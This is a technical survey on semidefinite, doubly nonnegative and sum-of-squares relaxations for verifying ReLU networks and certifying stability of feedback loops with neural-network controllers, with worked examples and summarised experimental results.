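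Replacing "copositive" by a sum S + N in the dual corresponds to replacing "completely positive" by "doubly nonnegative" in the original problem. A doubly nonnegative matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. The completely positive and doubly nonnegative cones are equal up to size four but differ at size five. For example, the matrix with 1 on the diagonal, (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618 between neighbours on the circle and 0 elsewhere is doubly nonnegative. It is not completely positive, because the trace of its product with the Horn matrix is 5 − 6.18 = −1.18.

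Each cone contains the previous one, which puts the bounds in a fixed order when the other conditions are the same:

plain semidefinite ≤ doubly nonnegative ≤ completely positive = true minimum.

The standard semidefinite program for this task, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed in 2018, uses a different cone, leaves out the squared equations of the network, and adds precomputed upper bounds on the unit outputs. For one hidden layer and box-shaped inputs, the doubly nonnegative program already implies those bounds if they come from interval arithmetic, so the order holds in this case too. The bounds follow because the gap between a unit's input and its upper bound is a nonnegative combination of slacks, and the product of each slack with w is a nonnegative entry of X.

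### What each condition contributes

Brown and colleagues tested the doubly nonnegative program on 100 random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ten units and one output. They drew the weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, let each input range from −1 to 0.1, and minimized the output. They used a mixed-integer solver, which searches over the activation patterns, to find the true minimum. They then removed one type of condition at a time.

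| Condition left out | Relative error of the bound |
|---|---|
| None | Often zero |
| Linear equations for the input limits | Usually moderate, sometimes zero |
| Squared equations of the network | 63 to 40,000 |
| Nonnegativity of the entries of X | 243 to 51,000 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the last row as errors of 10² to 10⁴.

A single unit shows why the bounds are so large when the entries of X are not required to be nonnegative. Let x range from −1 to 1, so that the largest value of w = ReLU(x) is 1. Without the nonnegativity condition, the program can set both w and w − x to any number T, with 2T² as the entry for each of their squares and 0 for their product. The matrix is positive semidefinite and all the equations hold, so the bound on w is infinite. However, the entry for the product of the slacks 1 − x and 1 + x is then 1 − 4T², which is negative when T exceeds ½. Requiring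 this entry to be nonnegative limits the entry for w² to at most 1, and the bound on w becomes exactly 1.

The same construction extends to the ten-unit networks if at least one output weight is negative, so the programs in the last row were probably unbounded in most cases. The reported errors may only reflect where the solver stopped. This makes the exact figures less informative, but the probable unboundedness is a stronger reason to keep the condition.

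Leaving out the linear input equations does much less harm. The squared equation alone implies |aᵢᵀz| ≤ |bᵢ|, and bᵢ is positive for all four limits of this box, so the input in the relaxed solution stays inside the box.

The full program was usually tighter than three earlier semidefinite relaxations, and its median error was orders of magnitude smaller. Two of the three relaxations were sometimes exact, but the third, from 2018, never was. All three did far better than the programs with a missing condition, and Brown and colleagues attribute this to the extra bounds that the three relaxations include.

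They also found that a solution with rank above one can be exact. Their example network has two inputs and hidden layers of four, four and two units, and the output reaches its minimum of −2 at all four corners of the input square. The solver returned a bound of −2.0002 and a matrix that factors into four nonnegative columns, one for each corner. The rank-one test from the five-unit loops would have been inconclusive here. A nonnegative factorisation proves exactness at any rank, although it may be hard to find.

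### A factor with two columns

For the ten-unit network, z has 30 entries: two parts for each of the 13 inputs, units and outputs, and four slacks. Z therefore has 31 rows and 496 distinct entries. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns to 62 by writing Z = YYᵀ, where Y has 31 rows and two columns, and solving for Y. Every matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so they no longer need to impose that condition. However, the problem is no longer convex, and a solver may stop at a local minimum.

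This is the Burer–Monteiro factorisation. *An Overview of the Burer-Monteiro Method for Certifiable Robot Perception* (Papalia, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes its usual form, which starts with few columns and adds another whenever a check shows that the solution is not globally optimal. The paper reports that the method handles matrices with tens of thousands of rows in seconds on a laptop, whereas general solvers can struggle with hundreds. Zhang and colleagues keep the number of columns at two.

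They used the same kind of random weights and the same input range, and tested 100 networks per configuration. They varied the width of networks with one hidden layer and the depth of networks with four units per hidden layer. The doubly nonnegative bound was exact in all but two instances, while the 2018 program's bound became looser as the networks grew. The search with two columns reached the doubly nonnegative bound in 84 to 100 per cent of the queries, depending on the configuration, and in 95 per cent for the ten-unit network. Each search started from the network's response at the centre of the input set, so searching from additional points might find some of the missing optima.

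When Y has two columns, however, the search never reaches the extra matrices that the relaxation allows. Each row of Y is a vector in the plane, and each entry of Z is the inner product of two rows. If no entry of Z is negative, no two rows are more than 90 degrees apart, so they all fit in a quarter of the plane. Rotating that quarter onto the nonnegative quadrant makes every entry of Y nonnegative and leaves YYᵀ unchanged. Z is therefore completely positive, and the value found is a weighted average of the network's outputs at no more than two permitted inputs.

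Such an average cannot be below the true minimum. When the two-column value matches the mixed-integer solution, the local search has succeeded, but the relaxation may still not be tight. The evidence for tightness comes from the doubly nonnegative bound. In the two instances where this bound was not exact, it lies below the true minimum, so no Y with two columns can reach it. This argument fails for three columns because the five-by-five matrix above has rank three.

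The two-column value alone therefore proves no more about safety than evaluating the network at a few inputs would, so a guarantee requires a certificate.

### Why the certificate is as large as the original problem

A certificate consists of a value for γ and multipliers for all conditions. After subtracting the multiples of the equations, the matrix of the objective minus γ must equal S + N, with S positive semidefinite and N elementwise nonnegative. The trace of (S + N)Z is nonnegative for every doubly nonnegative Z, so γ is a lower bound. For γ to equal the objective value at YYᵀ, SY must also be zero, and N must be zero wherever YYᵀ is positive.

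In many applications, only one choice of multipliers meets these requirements. Papalia and colleagues explain that the multipliers are unique if the gradients of the active constraints at Y are linearly independent. Solving a linear system then gives the multipliers, and a single Cholesky factorisation checks S. Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, prove that the plain semidefinite program has unique multipliers if no unit's input is zero at the solution.

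With the elementwise conditions, the multipliers are no longer unique. Suppose that the ten-unit network reaches its minimum at a corner of the input box. One part of each of the 13 pairs is then zero, and so are two of the four slacks. These 15 zeros make 345 of the 465 entries above the diagonal of Z zero. Y has only 62 entries, so the gradients of these 345 active constraints cannot be linearly independent. The solver returns one of many possible sets of multipliers, and S may not be positive semidefinite for that set even when another set would work.

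Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the admissible multipliers that maximise the smallest eigenvalue of S. This requires solving a semidefinite program with a matrix as large as the one the factorisation was meant to avoid. In their tests, every value the search certified was optimal. In 0.075 per cent of the queries, the value was correct but the solver timed out before finding a certificate. They note that the search can stop as soon as it finds any suitable S, and they leave a faster method to future work.

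An imperfect certificate can still be useful. Chiu and Zhang show for the plain program that, if R² is an upper bound on the trace of Z, any multipliers with the right signs prove the lower bound

γ + R² min(0, smallest eigenvalue of S).

The same argument holds with N included, because the trace of NZ is nonnegative. If the smallest eigenvalue is −10⁻⁶ and R² is 100, the bound drops by only 0.0001. This correction would turn many slightly infeasible solutions into valid bounds without solving the large program to full convergence.

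Hou, Tang and Toh (2025), in *A low-rank augmented Lagrangian method for doubly nonnegative relaxations*, compute the multipliers along with the solution. Their method enforces the linear equations exactly, penalises negative entries and violated product constraints, and adjusts the number of columns as it runs. They designed it for mixed-binary quadratic programs, a class that includes the verification problem above.

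### Larger and trained networks

To compare running times, Zhang and colleagues used a toy network with k inputs, k hidden layers of k units each and k outputs. All weights were 1, all biases were 0, and the input set was a single point. The interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11, with 121 ReLU units, while the time for the two-column search grew much more slowly. This test measures only computation, because evaluating the network once at that single point gives the answer.

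The failure is consistent with the estimates in the fifth section. At k = 11, Z has about 300 rows and so roughly 45,000 elementwise conditions. A dense matrix with one row per condition takes about 16 GB. Hou and colleagues report that first-order solvers, which avoid the dense matrix, handle up to about 2,000 rows.

None of these experiments used a trained network, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the doubly nonnegative bound is still usually exact for trained and larger ones. For the plain semidefinite program there is such evidence. Chiu and Zhang applied the factorisation, with at most ten columns, to classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 units. For 1,000 correctly classified images, they counted how many they could prove safe against any change up to a given Euclidean length:

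| Training and radius | Upper limit from attacks | Factorised program with unit bounds | Branch and bound | Best linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 672 | 209 |
| Adversarial, 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 248 | 11 |
| Ordinary, 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 124 | 37 |

The factorised program took 47 to 156 seconds per image in these three cases, while the 2022 version of branch and bound had a limit of 300 seconds. Semidefinite bounds can be close to exact on trained networks even without the elementwise conditions, although the gap widens as the radius grows.

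A few of those nonnegativity conditions may be enough to narrow the gap. In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio multiply the upper and lower bounds on units in adjacent layers and add the resulting constraints to a semidefinite program with one smaller matrix per layer. If the bounds are written with slack variables, these products are entries of X, which the doubly nonnegative program already requires to be nonnegative. On random networks, the first 20 per cent of the products brought most of the improvement. On a trained network with five hidden layers of 100 units, using at most that share raised the proportion of images certified from 60 to 82 per cent and the time per image from 1,900 to 3,297 seconds. The method also certified 82 per cent of images for a network with seven hidden layers of 1,024 units, where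 attacks had shown that at most 89 per cent could be certified, but it took over an hour and a half per image.

### Programs without a strict interior

Interior-point methods move through positive definite matrices, so they work best when the program is strictly feasible, meaning that some positive definite Z satisfies all the equations. Without strict feasibility, the optimal values of a semidefinite program and its dual may differ, or there may be no multipliers that attain the dual value, and rounding errors can lead to wrong answers.

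The doubly nonnegative program above is never strictly feasible, whatever the depth of the network. As Hou and colleagues show for Burer's general form, the vector gᵢ = (−bᵢ, aᵢ) satisfies

gᵢᵀZgᵢ = bᵢ² − 2bᵢaᵢᵀz + aᵢᵀXaᵢ = bᵢ² − 2bᵢ² + bᵢ² = 0

for every feasible Z, so Z is singular. This affects the certificate search. Zhang and colleagues treat a negative result as proof that Y is not optimal only under a regularity condition, such as strict feasibility. Since strict feasibility fails here, a correct solution might have no exact certificate at all. A certificate that the search does find is still valid.

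Because the vectors gᵢ are known in advance, facial reduction can remove the singularity they cause. As defined in *Facial Reduction for Symmetry Reduced Semidefinite Doubly Nonnegative Programs* (2019), it substitutes Z = VRVᵀ, where the columns of V span the remaining directions and R is a smaller matrix. The ten-unit network has 15 equations, so R has 16 rows instead of Z's 31, and the bound stays the same. For a related class of programs, *Exact Convex Reformulations of Binary Quadratic Programs from Facially Reduced Semidefinite Relaxations* (2026) warns that this removes the singularity due to the equations but may not make the other conditions strictly feasible. Hou and colleagues instead replace the squared equations with AX = bzᵀ, where the rows of A are the vectors aᵢᵀ. This gives the same optimal value and keeps the constraint matrices sparse.

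Deep networks also cause numerical problems for the plain semidefinite program of 2018, which has no squared equations of this kind. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, calculated how large the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible matrix can be. They trained classifiers with 20 units per layer and used 512-bit arithmetic to keep rounding errors small. On the handwritten digits, the average maximum fell from 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. The solver finished 18 per cent of the instances with ten layers and none with 16.

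Units that are always off are one reason the matrix's smallest eigenvalue can be close to zero. If the precomputed upper bound u on a unit's output is zero, the diagonal entry for that unit must be zero, and a positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal is singular. Ueda and colleagues remove such units beforehand, but a small positive bound has almost the same effect. The program limits the diagonal entry to u times the unit's output, and hence to u², so a unit with u = 0.001 keeps the smallest eigenvalue at or below 10⁻⁶. Ueda and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the smallest eigenvalue that depends on the weights entering each unit, so one unit with very small incoming weights is enough to push the eigenvalue towards zero. This limit does not fully explain the effect of depth, because it also contains a factor that can grow from layer to layer.

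They tried five remedies on networks with full-size images and ordinary double-precision arithmetic. Two of them helped substantially:

| Layers | Original program solved | ReLU equation relaxed by 0.01 | Bounds on intermediate layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The other three, a leaky ReLU and two ways of rescaling the problem, solved at most 8 per cent of the ten-layer instances. Relaxing the ReLU equation noticeably weakened the bounds, whereas removing the intermediate bounds made little difference on the instances that every method could solve. Ueda and colleagues conclude that the intermediate bounds, which later semidefinite programs adopted from linear relaxations, do more harm than good in deep networks. Chiu and Zhang's results qualify this conclusion for shallow networks. On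 the ordinarily trained network with two hidden layers, adding unit bounds at radius 0.7 raised the number of certified images from 187 to 381.

Ueda and colleagues did not try facial reduction, because finding the singular directions would require solving a series of semidefinite programs. Directions that come from the equations of the doubly nonnegative program can be read directly from those equations, but those caused by a deep network's nearly inactive units have to be computed.

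## Nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers and sum-of-squares certificates

The earlier stability tests need a linear plant, because the change in a quadratic V is a quadratic form only when the plant is linear. With a polynomial plant, the change is a polynomial of higher degree. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* extends the tests to this case by replacing quadratic forms with polynomials, and positive semidefinite matrices with sums of squares.

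### The loop as a set of polynomial constraints

Let the plant be x⁺ = f(x, u), where x⁺ is the next state and every entry of f is a polynomial. Each ReLU unit contributes the three relations from the first section, w ≥ 0, w − v ≥ 0 and w(w − v) = 0. Together, these constraints describe the loop exactly, since each x determines w, u and x⁺ uniquely. Biases cause no difficulty because they only add constants to the polynomials.

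V may depend on the outputs w as well as on x. Its next value then involves the next outputs w⁺, so the test needs a second copy of the unit constraints for the next step. The loop is globally stable if some polynomial V satisfies

V(x, w) ≥ 0 and V(x, w) − V(x⁺, w⁺) ≥ |x|²

at every point that meets the constraints. The proof sums the second inequality over time, as in the first section.

A polynomial in x and w is a piecewise polynomial in x, so it can prove convergence in cases where a polynomial in x alone cannot. One example is the plant x⁺ = 0.5x + xu with the controller u = −ReLU(x). A negative state halves at each step, while a positive state moves to x(0.5 − x). The state converges to zero from every start. From 10, for example, it jumps to −95 and then shrinks to zero. No polynomial in x alone can prove this. A nonnegative, nonconstant polynomial grows like xᵈ for some even d, so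 for large positive x its value after one step grows like x²ᵈ.

V = x² + w⁴ does prove it. From a negative state, V falls from x² to x²/4. From x ≥ 0.5, the next state is zero or negative, so w⁺ = 0 and V falls by 0.75x² + x³. From x between 0 and 0.5, the next state is positive but at most half as large. V therefore falls by at least 0.75x² in every case, so (4/3)V falls by at least the required |x|².

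### Products of w and w − v as multipliers

To find such a V by semidefinite programming, one looks for an identity

V(x, w) − V(x⁺, w⁺) − |x|² = σ₀ + Σ σᵢgᵢ + Σ σᵢⱼgᵢgⱼ + Σ pₖhₖ.

The gᵢ are the nonnegative quantities w and w − v for all units at both steps, and the hₖ are the expressions that the constraints set to zero. Every σ is a sum of squares, and the pₖ are arbitrary polynomials, so the right side is nonnegative at any point the loop can reach. For fixed degrees, the unknown coefficients enter linearly and each σ corresponds to a positive semidefinite matrix, as in the second section.

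The products gᵢgⱼ serve the same purpose as the elementwise nonnegative matrix N in the quadratic tests. If every weight σᵢⱼ is constant, the weighted products sum to rᵀNr, where r is the vector of the gᵢ. The multiplier pₖ of w(w − v) = 0 generalises the free diagonal J. For a linear plant without biases and a quadratic V in x alone, constant weights give the reduced set with its nonnegative relaxation. The polynomial version also lets the weights vary with the state.

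Products can matter even with one unit. An example is the first section's loop x⁺ = −2x + 2.1 ReLU(x) with V = x² + (x⁺)², which is quadratic in x and w. To verify the decrease, let a = w − x and b = w, and let c and d be the same two quantities at the next step. Then d − c = x⁺ = 2a + 0.1b. Multiplying by c and using cd = 0 gives

−c² = 2ac + 0.1bc.

The products ac and bc are nonnegative, so c must be zero. The next state x⁺ is therefore never negative, and the state after it is 0.1x⁺. Since |x⁺| ≤ 2|x|, V falls by at least 0.96x². Without these two inequalities, the equations would allow the unit to stay off at both steps, and the state could go from −1 to 2 and then to −4.

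### Limits on what the search can find

*Stability and performance verification* also gives a condition under which a polynomial V in x alone exists on a bounded region. The condition requires a twice continuously differentiable function W that is at least |x|² and falls by at least |x|² at every step. The paper leaves open whether every exponentially stable loop has such a W.

The loop just described shows that the answer is no. W would have its minimum at the origin, so near the origin it would equal a constant plus a multiple of x², up to smaller terms. But x² quadruples when the state goes from a small negative value −t to 2t. So no such W exists, and no polynomial in x alone, of any degree, can prove that the loop is stable, even though it is exponentially stable.

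No formula can give a sufficient degree in advance for all loops, because such a formula would contradict the undecidability result from the first section. The proof of that result uses two ReLU units per state, because ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1 limits x to [−1, 1].

A different hardness result concerns a single neuron. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, point out that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard even then, and credit a 1999 paper by Blondel and Tsitsiklis. That theorem concerns loops of the form

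x⁺ = (A₀ + ν(cᵀx)A₁)x,

where ν is a fixed nonconstant function, such as a saturation, whose values lie between its limits at −∞ and +∞. The matrices and the vector c are the input to the problem, and the number of states may grow. The neuron's output multiplies the state, so the plant is bilinear. In the linear plants of the earlier sections, the network's output is only added to the state, and those loops do not have this form.

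Deciding whether a polynomial plant of degree five is locally asymptotically stable is co-NP-hard even without a controller. Let p(y) = Σ Qᵢⱼyᵢ²yⱼ², the polynomial used in the second section to test whether Q is copositive, and consider the plant y⁺ = (1 − p(y))y. Every trajectory stays on the line through the origin on which it starts. Near the origin, it moves toward the origin if p is positive on that line, stays still if p is zero and moves away if p is negative. The plant is therefore locally asymptotically stable exactly when p is positive away from the origin, which means that Q is strictly copositive. Strict copositivity is as hard to decide as copositivity, because adding a sufficiently small multiple of the identity to Q turns one question into the other.

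### From a decreasing function to a region of attraction

Many plants have no globally stabilising controller because their actuators are limited. For these plants, the aim is to certify a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the loop returns to the origin. The obvious approach is to require V to decrease only on a chosen set 𝒬, by adding the inequality that defines 𝒬 to the list of gᵢ.

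A nonnegative function that decreases on a bounded set is not enough to prove stability, as Detailleur, Ducard and Onder show with the unstable system x⁺ = 2x on the set |x| ≤ 0.5. The function V = (x² − 4)²/5 is nonnegative, and on this set it falls at each step by 4.8x² − 3x⁴, which is more than x² everywhere except the origin. But V has a local maximum at the origin, so it falls as the state moves away. If the decrease condition held globally, V would have to keep falling, which would force the state to converge. Here the state eventually leaves the set, and the condition no longer applies.

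Earlier work dealt with this by allowing only a positive definite V, usually xᵀPx, and then solving a second program for the largest γ such that the set V ≤ γ lies inside 𝒬. Trajectories cannot leave that set, so it belongs to the region of attraction. But restricting V to xᵀPx excludes many useful functions, and the first program does not optimize V for the size of the final region.

The first improvement allows a wider choice of V, which may include sums of squares in x and w, and products of the constraints, provided that each term is zero at the origin. For every unit, w or w − v is zero when x = 0, so each unit gives at least one such term. In the example x⁺ = 0.5x + xu above, w⁴ qualifies.

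The second improvement makes the region an unknown. The region has the form s(x) ≤ α, where s is a sum of squares that vanishes at the origin, and an extra condition requires every trajectory that starts in the region to stay there. Any solution then certifies the whole region. Because s and α multiply other unknowns, the algorithm alternates between two steps. The first keeps s fixed and searches for the largest α. The second keeps the multipliers attached to the region fixed and searches for a new s, with a constraint that prevents the region from shrinking.

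### Three examples and their certified regions

Detailleur, Ducard and Onder tested the algorithm on the plant

x₁⁺ = x₁ + 0.1x₂, x₂⁺ = 1.05x₂ + 0.1 sat(u),

where sat limits the input to the range from −1 to 1. No controller can bring back a state with |x₂| ≥ 2, since 1.05 · 2 − 0.1 = 2. The network has two hidden layers of five ReLU units, and two more units implement the saturation. They trained it on 62,500 samples from a model predictive controller, which plans ten steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step.

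Using polynomials of degree six, the algorithm started from an ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 0.1 based on the linearised loop and stopped after seven iterations. Because P is at least the identity matrix, the first ellipse has an area of at most 0.31. The published coefficients give a final region with an area of about 3.0, at least nine times as large. Its boundary crosses the x₁-axis at −0.90 and 0.93 and the x₂-axis at −0.93 and 0.94. The region is smaller than the set on which the model predictive controller is feasible, but it includes some points outside that set.

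These figures measure the growth from a deliberately small start. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder did not run the older two-program procedure on this loop for comparison with the new algorithm, and they report no solver times. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, October 2025) sets out the theory in more detail but uses the same two examples, with the same numerical results and again without solver times.

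The other example is a mass on a spring with a nonlinear damper and a limited input. It has two states, and its controller has two smooth units instead of ReLUs. Each unit computes

y = v/2 + √(c + v²/4), with c ≈ 0.48,

which is the larger solution of y(y − v) = c. Setting c = 0 gives the ReLU equation, so the same method applies with almost no change. A V of degree four proved global stability.

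In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (August 2025), Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues certified a neural-network controller for a small robot that balances on two wheels. The network has hidden layers of 18, 12 and 6 ReLU units, plus two units that keep the motor voltage within 2 volts. It imitates a model predictive controller that was too slow for the robot's processor.

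They used the richer family of functions V with the older procedure for finding the region. V decreases on an ellipsoid 𝒬, and the set V ≤ 1.95 lies inside 𝒬. They raised the size parameter of 𝒬 to 1.5 before the program became infeasible. A plot suggests that 𝒬 could not grow further because it had reached the edge of the model predictive controller's feasible set in the plane of the two velocities, so a differently shaped 𝒬 might have given a larger region.

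In experiments that started inside the certified region, the network held the robot's position with an average error of 1.7 centimetres, compared with 2.8 for a standard linear controller. The certificate covers a four-state linear model of the robot and does not account for the pendulum's nonlinear equations or the play in its gears.

### What "several hundred neurons" refers to

The October paper says that earlier work achieved promising results in global and local analyses, for networks of up to several hundred neurons. The number comes from *Stability and performance verification*, whose experiments cover only global stability. The plants are random and linear, the networks have no biases, V is quadratic, and no polynomial in the certificate has a degree above two. The solver times on a laptop were:

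| States | 10 units | 100 units | 200 units | 500 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 s | 1.20 s | 3.85 s | 59 s |
| 20 | 0.94 s | 10.95 s | 31.8 s | not solved |
| 30 | 1.38 s | 15.4 s | 59.4 s | not solved |
| 50 | 45.8 s | not solved | not solved | not solved |

In the unsolved cases, the software took more than two hours just to set up the program. A separate series with ten states used up to 30 layers of 20 units (600 units) and took at most 16.2 seconds.

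These certificates are much simpler than those in the local examples. The degree limit of two allows only constant weights on w and w − v, and the experiments included no products of these quantities. Without biases, the quadratic terms of the identity form a valid certificate on their own, so the linear terms w and w − v drop out. This leaves only the equation w(w − v) = 0 to describe each ReLU unit. The test therefore amounts to the diagonal constraints of the first section, which fail to certify the stable two-unit loop there.

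The run times also suggest that V depended only on the state. A general quadratic form in ten states and 500 outputs has 130,305 coefficients, far too many for an interior-point method to handle in a minute on a laptop.

The test nevertheless certified every stable loop in the experiment. Random networks of this kind evidently do not need stronger constraints, though they may say little about trained controllers. The published local certificates use products and higher degrees, and they involve far fewer units:

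| Plant | Units | Degree of the polynomials | Stability proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear, 10 states | 500 or 600 ReLUs | 2 | Global |
| Linear with limited input, 2 states | 12 ReLUs | 6 | Local |
| Linear model of the balancing robot, 4 states | 38 ReLUs | 4 | Local |
| Mass with nonlinear damper, 2 states | 2 smooth units | 4 for V | Global |

Apart from the limit on the input, every plant with a ReLU controller in this table is linear. The method allows polynomial plants, but the published examples do not yet show how large a ReLU controller it can certify for such a plant.

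### The size of the matrices

Higher degrees make the programs much larger. With 12 units and two states, a certificate that covers two steps has 26 independent variables, which are the two states and the unit outputs at both steps. A sum of squares of degree six in all 26 variables needs a matrix with 3,654 rows. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder therefore used only some of the possible monomials.

For the balancing robot, a full degree-four certificate in 80 variables needs 3,321 rows. The main sum of squares in the August paper has only about 140 rows. It includes quadratic terms in the states and control inputs, but each hidden unit appears only linearly before squaring. This restriction makes the program small enough to solve but could also make the certified region smaller than necessary.

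Another way to reduce the size is to split one large matrix into small blocks, each for a few variables that interact directly. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) gives the example of a polynomial whose variables form a chain. With 100 variables, the full matrix of degree four has 5,151 rows, while the sparse version has 99 blocks of six rows each. In general, such a split can weaken the bound.

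### When small blocks are exact

*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, July 2026) gives conditions under which splitting loses no accuracy. The result concerns the maximum of a linear function of a network's output when each input lies in a given interval. The network has one hidden layer and is not part of a feedback loop. "Order 2" means that the certificate contains polynomials of degree at most four.

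The method first removes the units that cannot switch, as in the digit classifier of the third section, and calls the rest undecided. Two undecided units are connected if some input affects both. The theorem requires that each undecided unit be connected to at most one other, so the units that remain are either single or in separate pairs.

Each pair must meet two further conditions. The shared inputs must enter both units through the same combination, up to scaling, so if 2z₁ + z₂ enters one unit, only a multiple of it enters the other. Each unit must also have private inputs strong enough to switch it on or off whatever the shared inputs are. For example, two units that receive p₁ + s and p₂ + s meet both conditions if the private inputs p₁ and p₂ range from −2 to 2 and the shared input s ranges from −1 to 1, because each private input can always outweigh the shared one. If the objective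 also meets an additional condition, the sparse relaxation of order 2 then gives the exact maximum.

Each block needs to cover only one or two units. A pair has five variables once its inputs are reduced to two private parts and one shared part, and a full basis of degree two in five variables has 21 monomials. A single unit with one combined input has two variables and six monomials. As the network grows, the number of blocks increases linearly with the number of units, but the size of each block stays the same.

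Most controllers do not have this structure. In the balancing robot's network, all 18 units of the first layer take the same four states as input. If three of these units are undecided, each is connected to two others and the theorem does not apply. Two undecided units are also too many in a fully connected layer, because neither has an input of its own that could override the shared ones, so the theorem covers only regions small enough to leave at most one unit undecided.

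## Deep networks in the loop and certificates that treat units separately

Products between units make the earlier tests strong, but their number grows with the square of the number of units. Diagonal constraints drop all of these products and keep one multiplier unknown per unit, so a controller with 64 units has 64 unknowns, compared with 8,128 for the reduced set.

The drawback of this saving is that, in a network without biases, the constraints wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0 all hold when every unit outputs zero, whatever the state is. The test must therefore show that V decreases even when the network outputs zero, which is impossible if the plant is unstable on its own. The first section's two-unit plant failed for this reason. Diagonal constraints can certify a controller for an unstable plant only if further information rules out the zero output.

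### Local bounds on each unit's input

Yin and colleagues rule it out by limiting how far each unit's input can move. For inputs between −δ and δ, the graph of tanh lies between a line of slope 1 and a line of slope α = tanh(δ)/δ. At δ = 0.1, α is 0.997, so the unit is almost linear. Each unit then satisfies

(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0.

With wᵢ = 0 the left side is −αᵢvᵢ², so the output can be zero only if the input is.

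The user chooses δ for the first layer, and interval arithmetic supplies the bounds for later layers. If the outputs wⱼ of one layer lie within rⱼ of cⱼ, a unit in the next layer with weights yⱼ and bias b has an input within Σ|yⱼ|rⱼ of Σyⱼcⱼ + b. These bounds determine the αᵢ, and the solver then looks for P and one nonnegative weight per unit. For an equilibrium at the origin, it must also satisfy

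WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ ≤ δ²

for every row Wᵢ of the first weight matrix. This condition ensures that the first-layer inputs stay within δ throughout the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1. A trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid therefore satisfies the constraints at the first step, so V falls and the next state is in the ellipsoid too. The argument then repeats at every step.

Increasing δ allows the ellipsoid to occupy a larger region but loosens the constraints. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

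Their first example is a 0.15 kg inverted pendulum, half a metre long. A network with two layers of 32 tanh units sets the torque 50 times a second, and the motor limits it to 0.7 newton metres. Gravity enters through sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright. The test treats θ − sin θ as one more nonlinear unit, which lies between 0 and 0.087θ for positive angles up to 0.73 radians. With δ = 0.1, the solver certified an ellipse of starting angles and velocities within 0.73 radians, or 42 degrees, of upright. This limit comes from the range assumed for the sine, since the motor is strong enough to hold the pendulum still at up to about 72 degrees.

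The second example steers a car at 28 metres per second. It has four states and a network of the same size, and the steering actuator is uncertain by up to 10 per cent. Yin and colleagues also tried a Zames–Falb constraint, which links each unit's values at successive steps. It raised the largest workable δ from 0.67 to 1.4. At δ = 0.6, it raised the determinant of P⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The region's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, not to the determinant itself as they state, so the region grew by about 85 per cent. The constraint needs one stored value per unit, so with four plant states and 64 units, the number of free entries in P rises from 10 to 2,346.

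Both networks use tanh. For a ReLU, the benefit of local bounds depends on the biases. If a unit's input is 1 at equilibrium and stays between 0 and 2, the unit is linear. If the input can fall to −1, α falls only to ½. A unit whose input is −1 at equilibrium and stays below 1 has slopes between 0 and ½. Without biases, every unit's input is zero at equilibrium, and any interval around zero gives the slopes 0 and 1. Local bounds then add nothing, which is consistent with the sixth section's result that local and global stability are equivalent for such loops.

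Interval arithmetic does not account for how the units in a layer vary together, so its bounds tend to widen from layer to layer. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) proposes a local bound that is also propagated layer by layer. The method applies to positive systems, whose states stay nonnegative, and uses a local version of Aizerman's conjecture, under which stability for a range of nonlinear functions follows from stability for linear ones.

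### The strengthened circle and Popov criteria

Another approach restores some of the products between units. In continuous time, control theorists call the test with a quadratic V and diagonal constraints the circle criterion. *Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria for the stability analysis of feedback systems* (Richardson, Turner and Gunn, 2023) adds the products wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) and wᵢwⱼ to this test, and lets the weight of wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) have either sign. It leaves out the products (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ), which the reduced set includes. All the terms it uses vanish when w = 0, so the plant must still be stable on its own.

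The Popov criterion uses a richer V. It adds the integral of each unit's output over its input, which for a ReLU is half the square of the output. V therefore becomes

xᵀPx + Σλᵢwᵢ², with λᵢ ≥ 0.

This can certify loops for which no quadratic V exists. One is the damped spring of the sixth section, with ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂ − 3w and w = ReLU(x₁). For

V = ½(x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²) + 1.5w²,

differentiating and using x₁w = w² gives V̇ = −V, so V decays exponentially.

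The strengthened Popov criterion combines this V with the added products. Its general form adds ReLUs of arbitrary combinations of the unit inputs to V. This creates products of unknowns, so Richardson and colleagues use two simplified versions. The simpler one keeps the original inputs and has only n more unknowns than the strengthened circle criterion. Both versions require D₁₁ = 0, which excludes controllers with more than one hidden layer.

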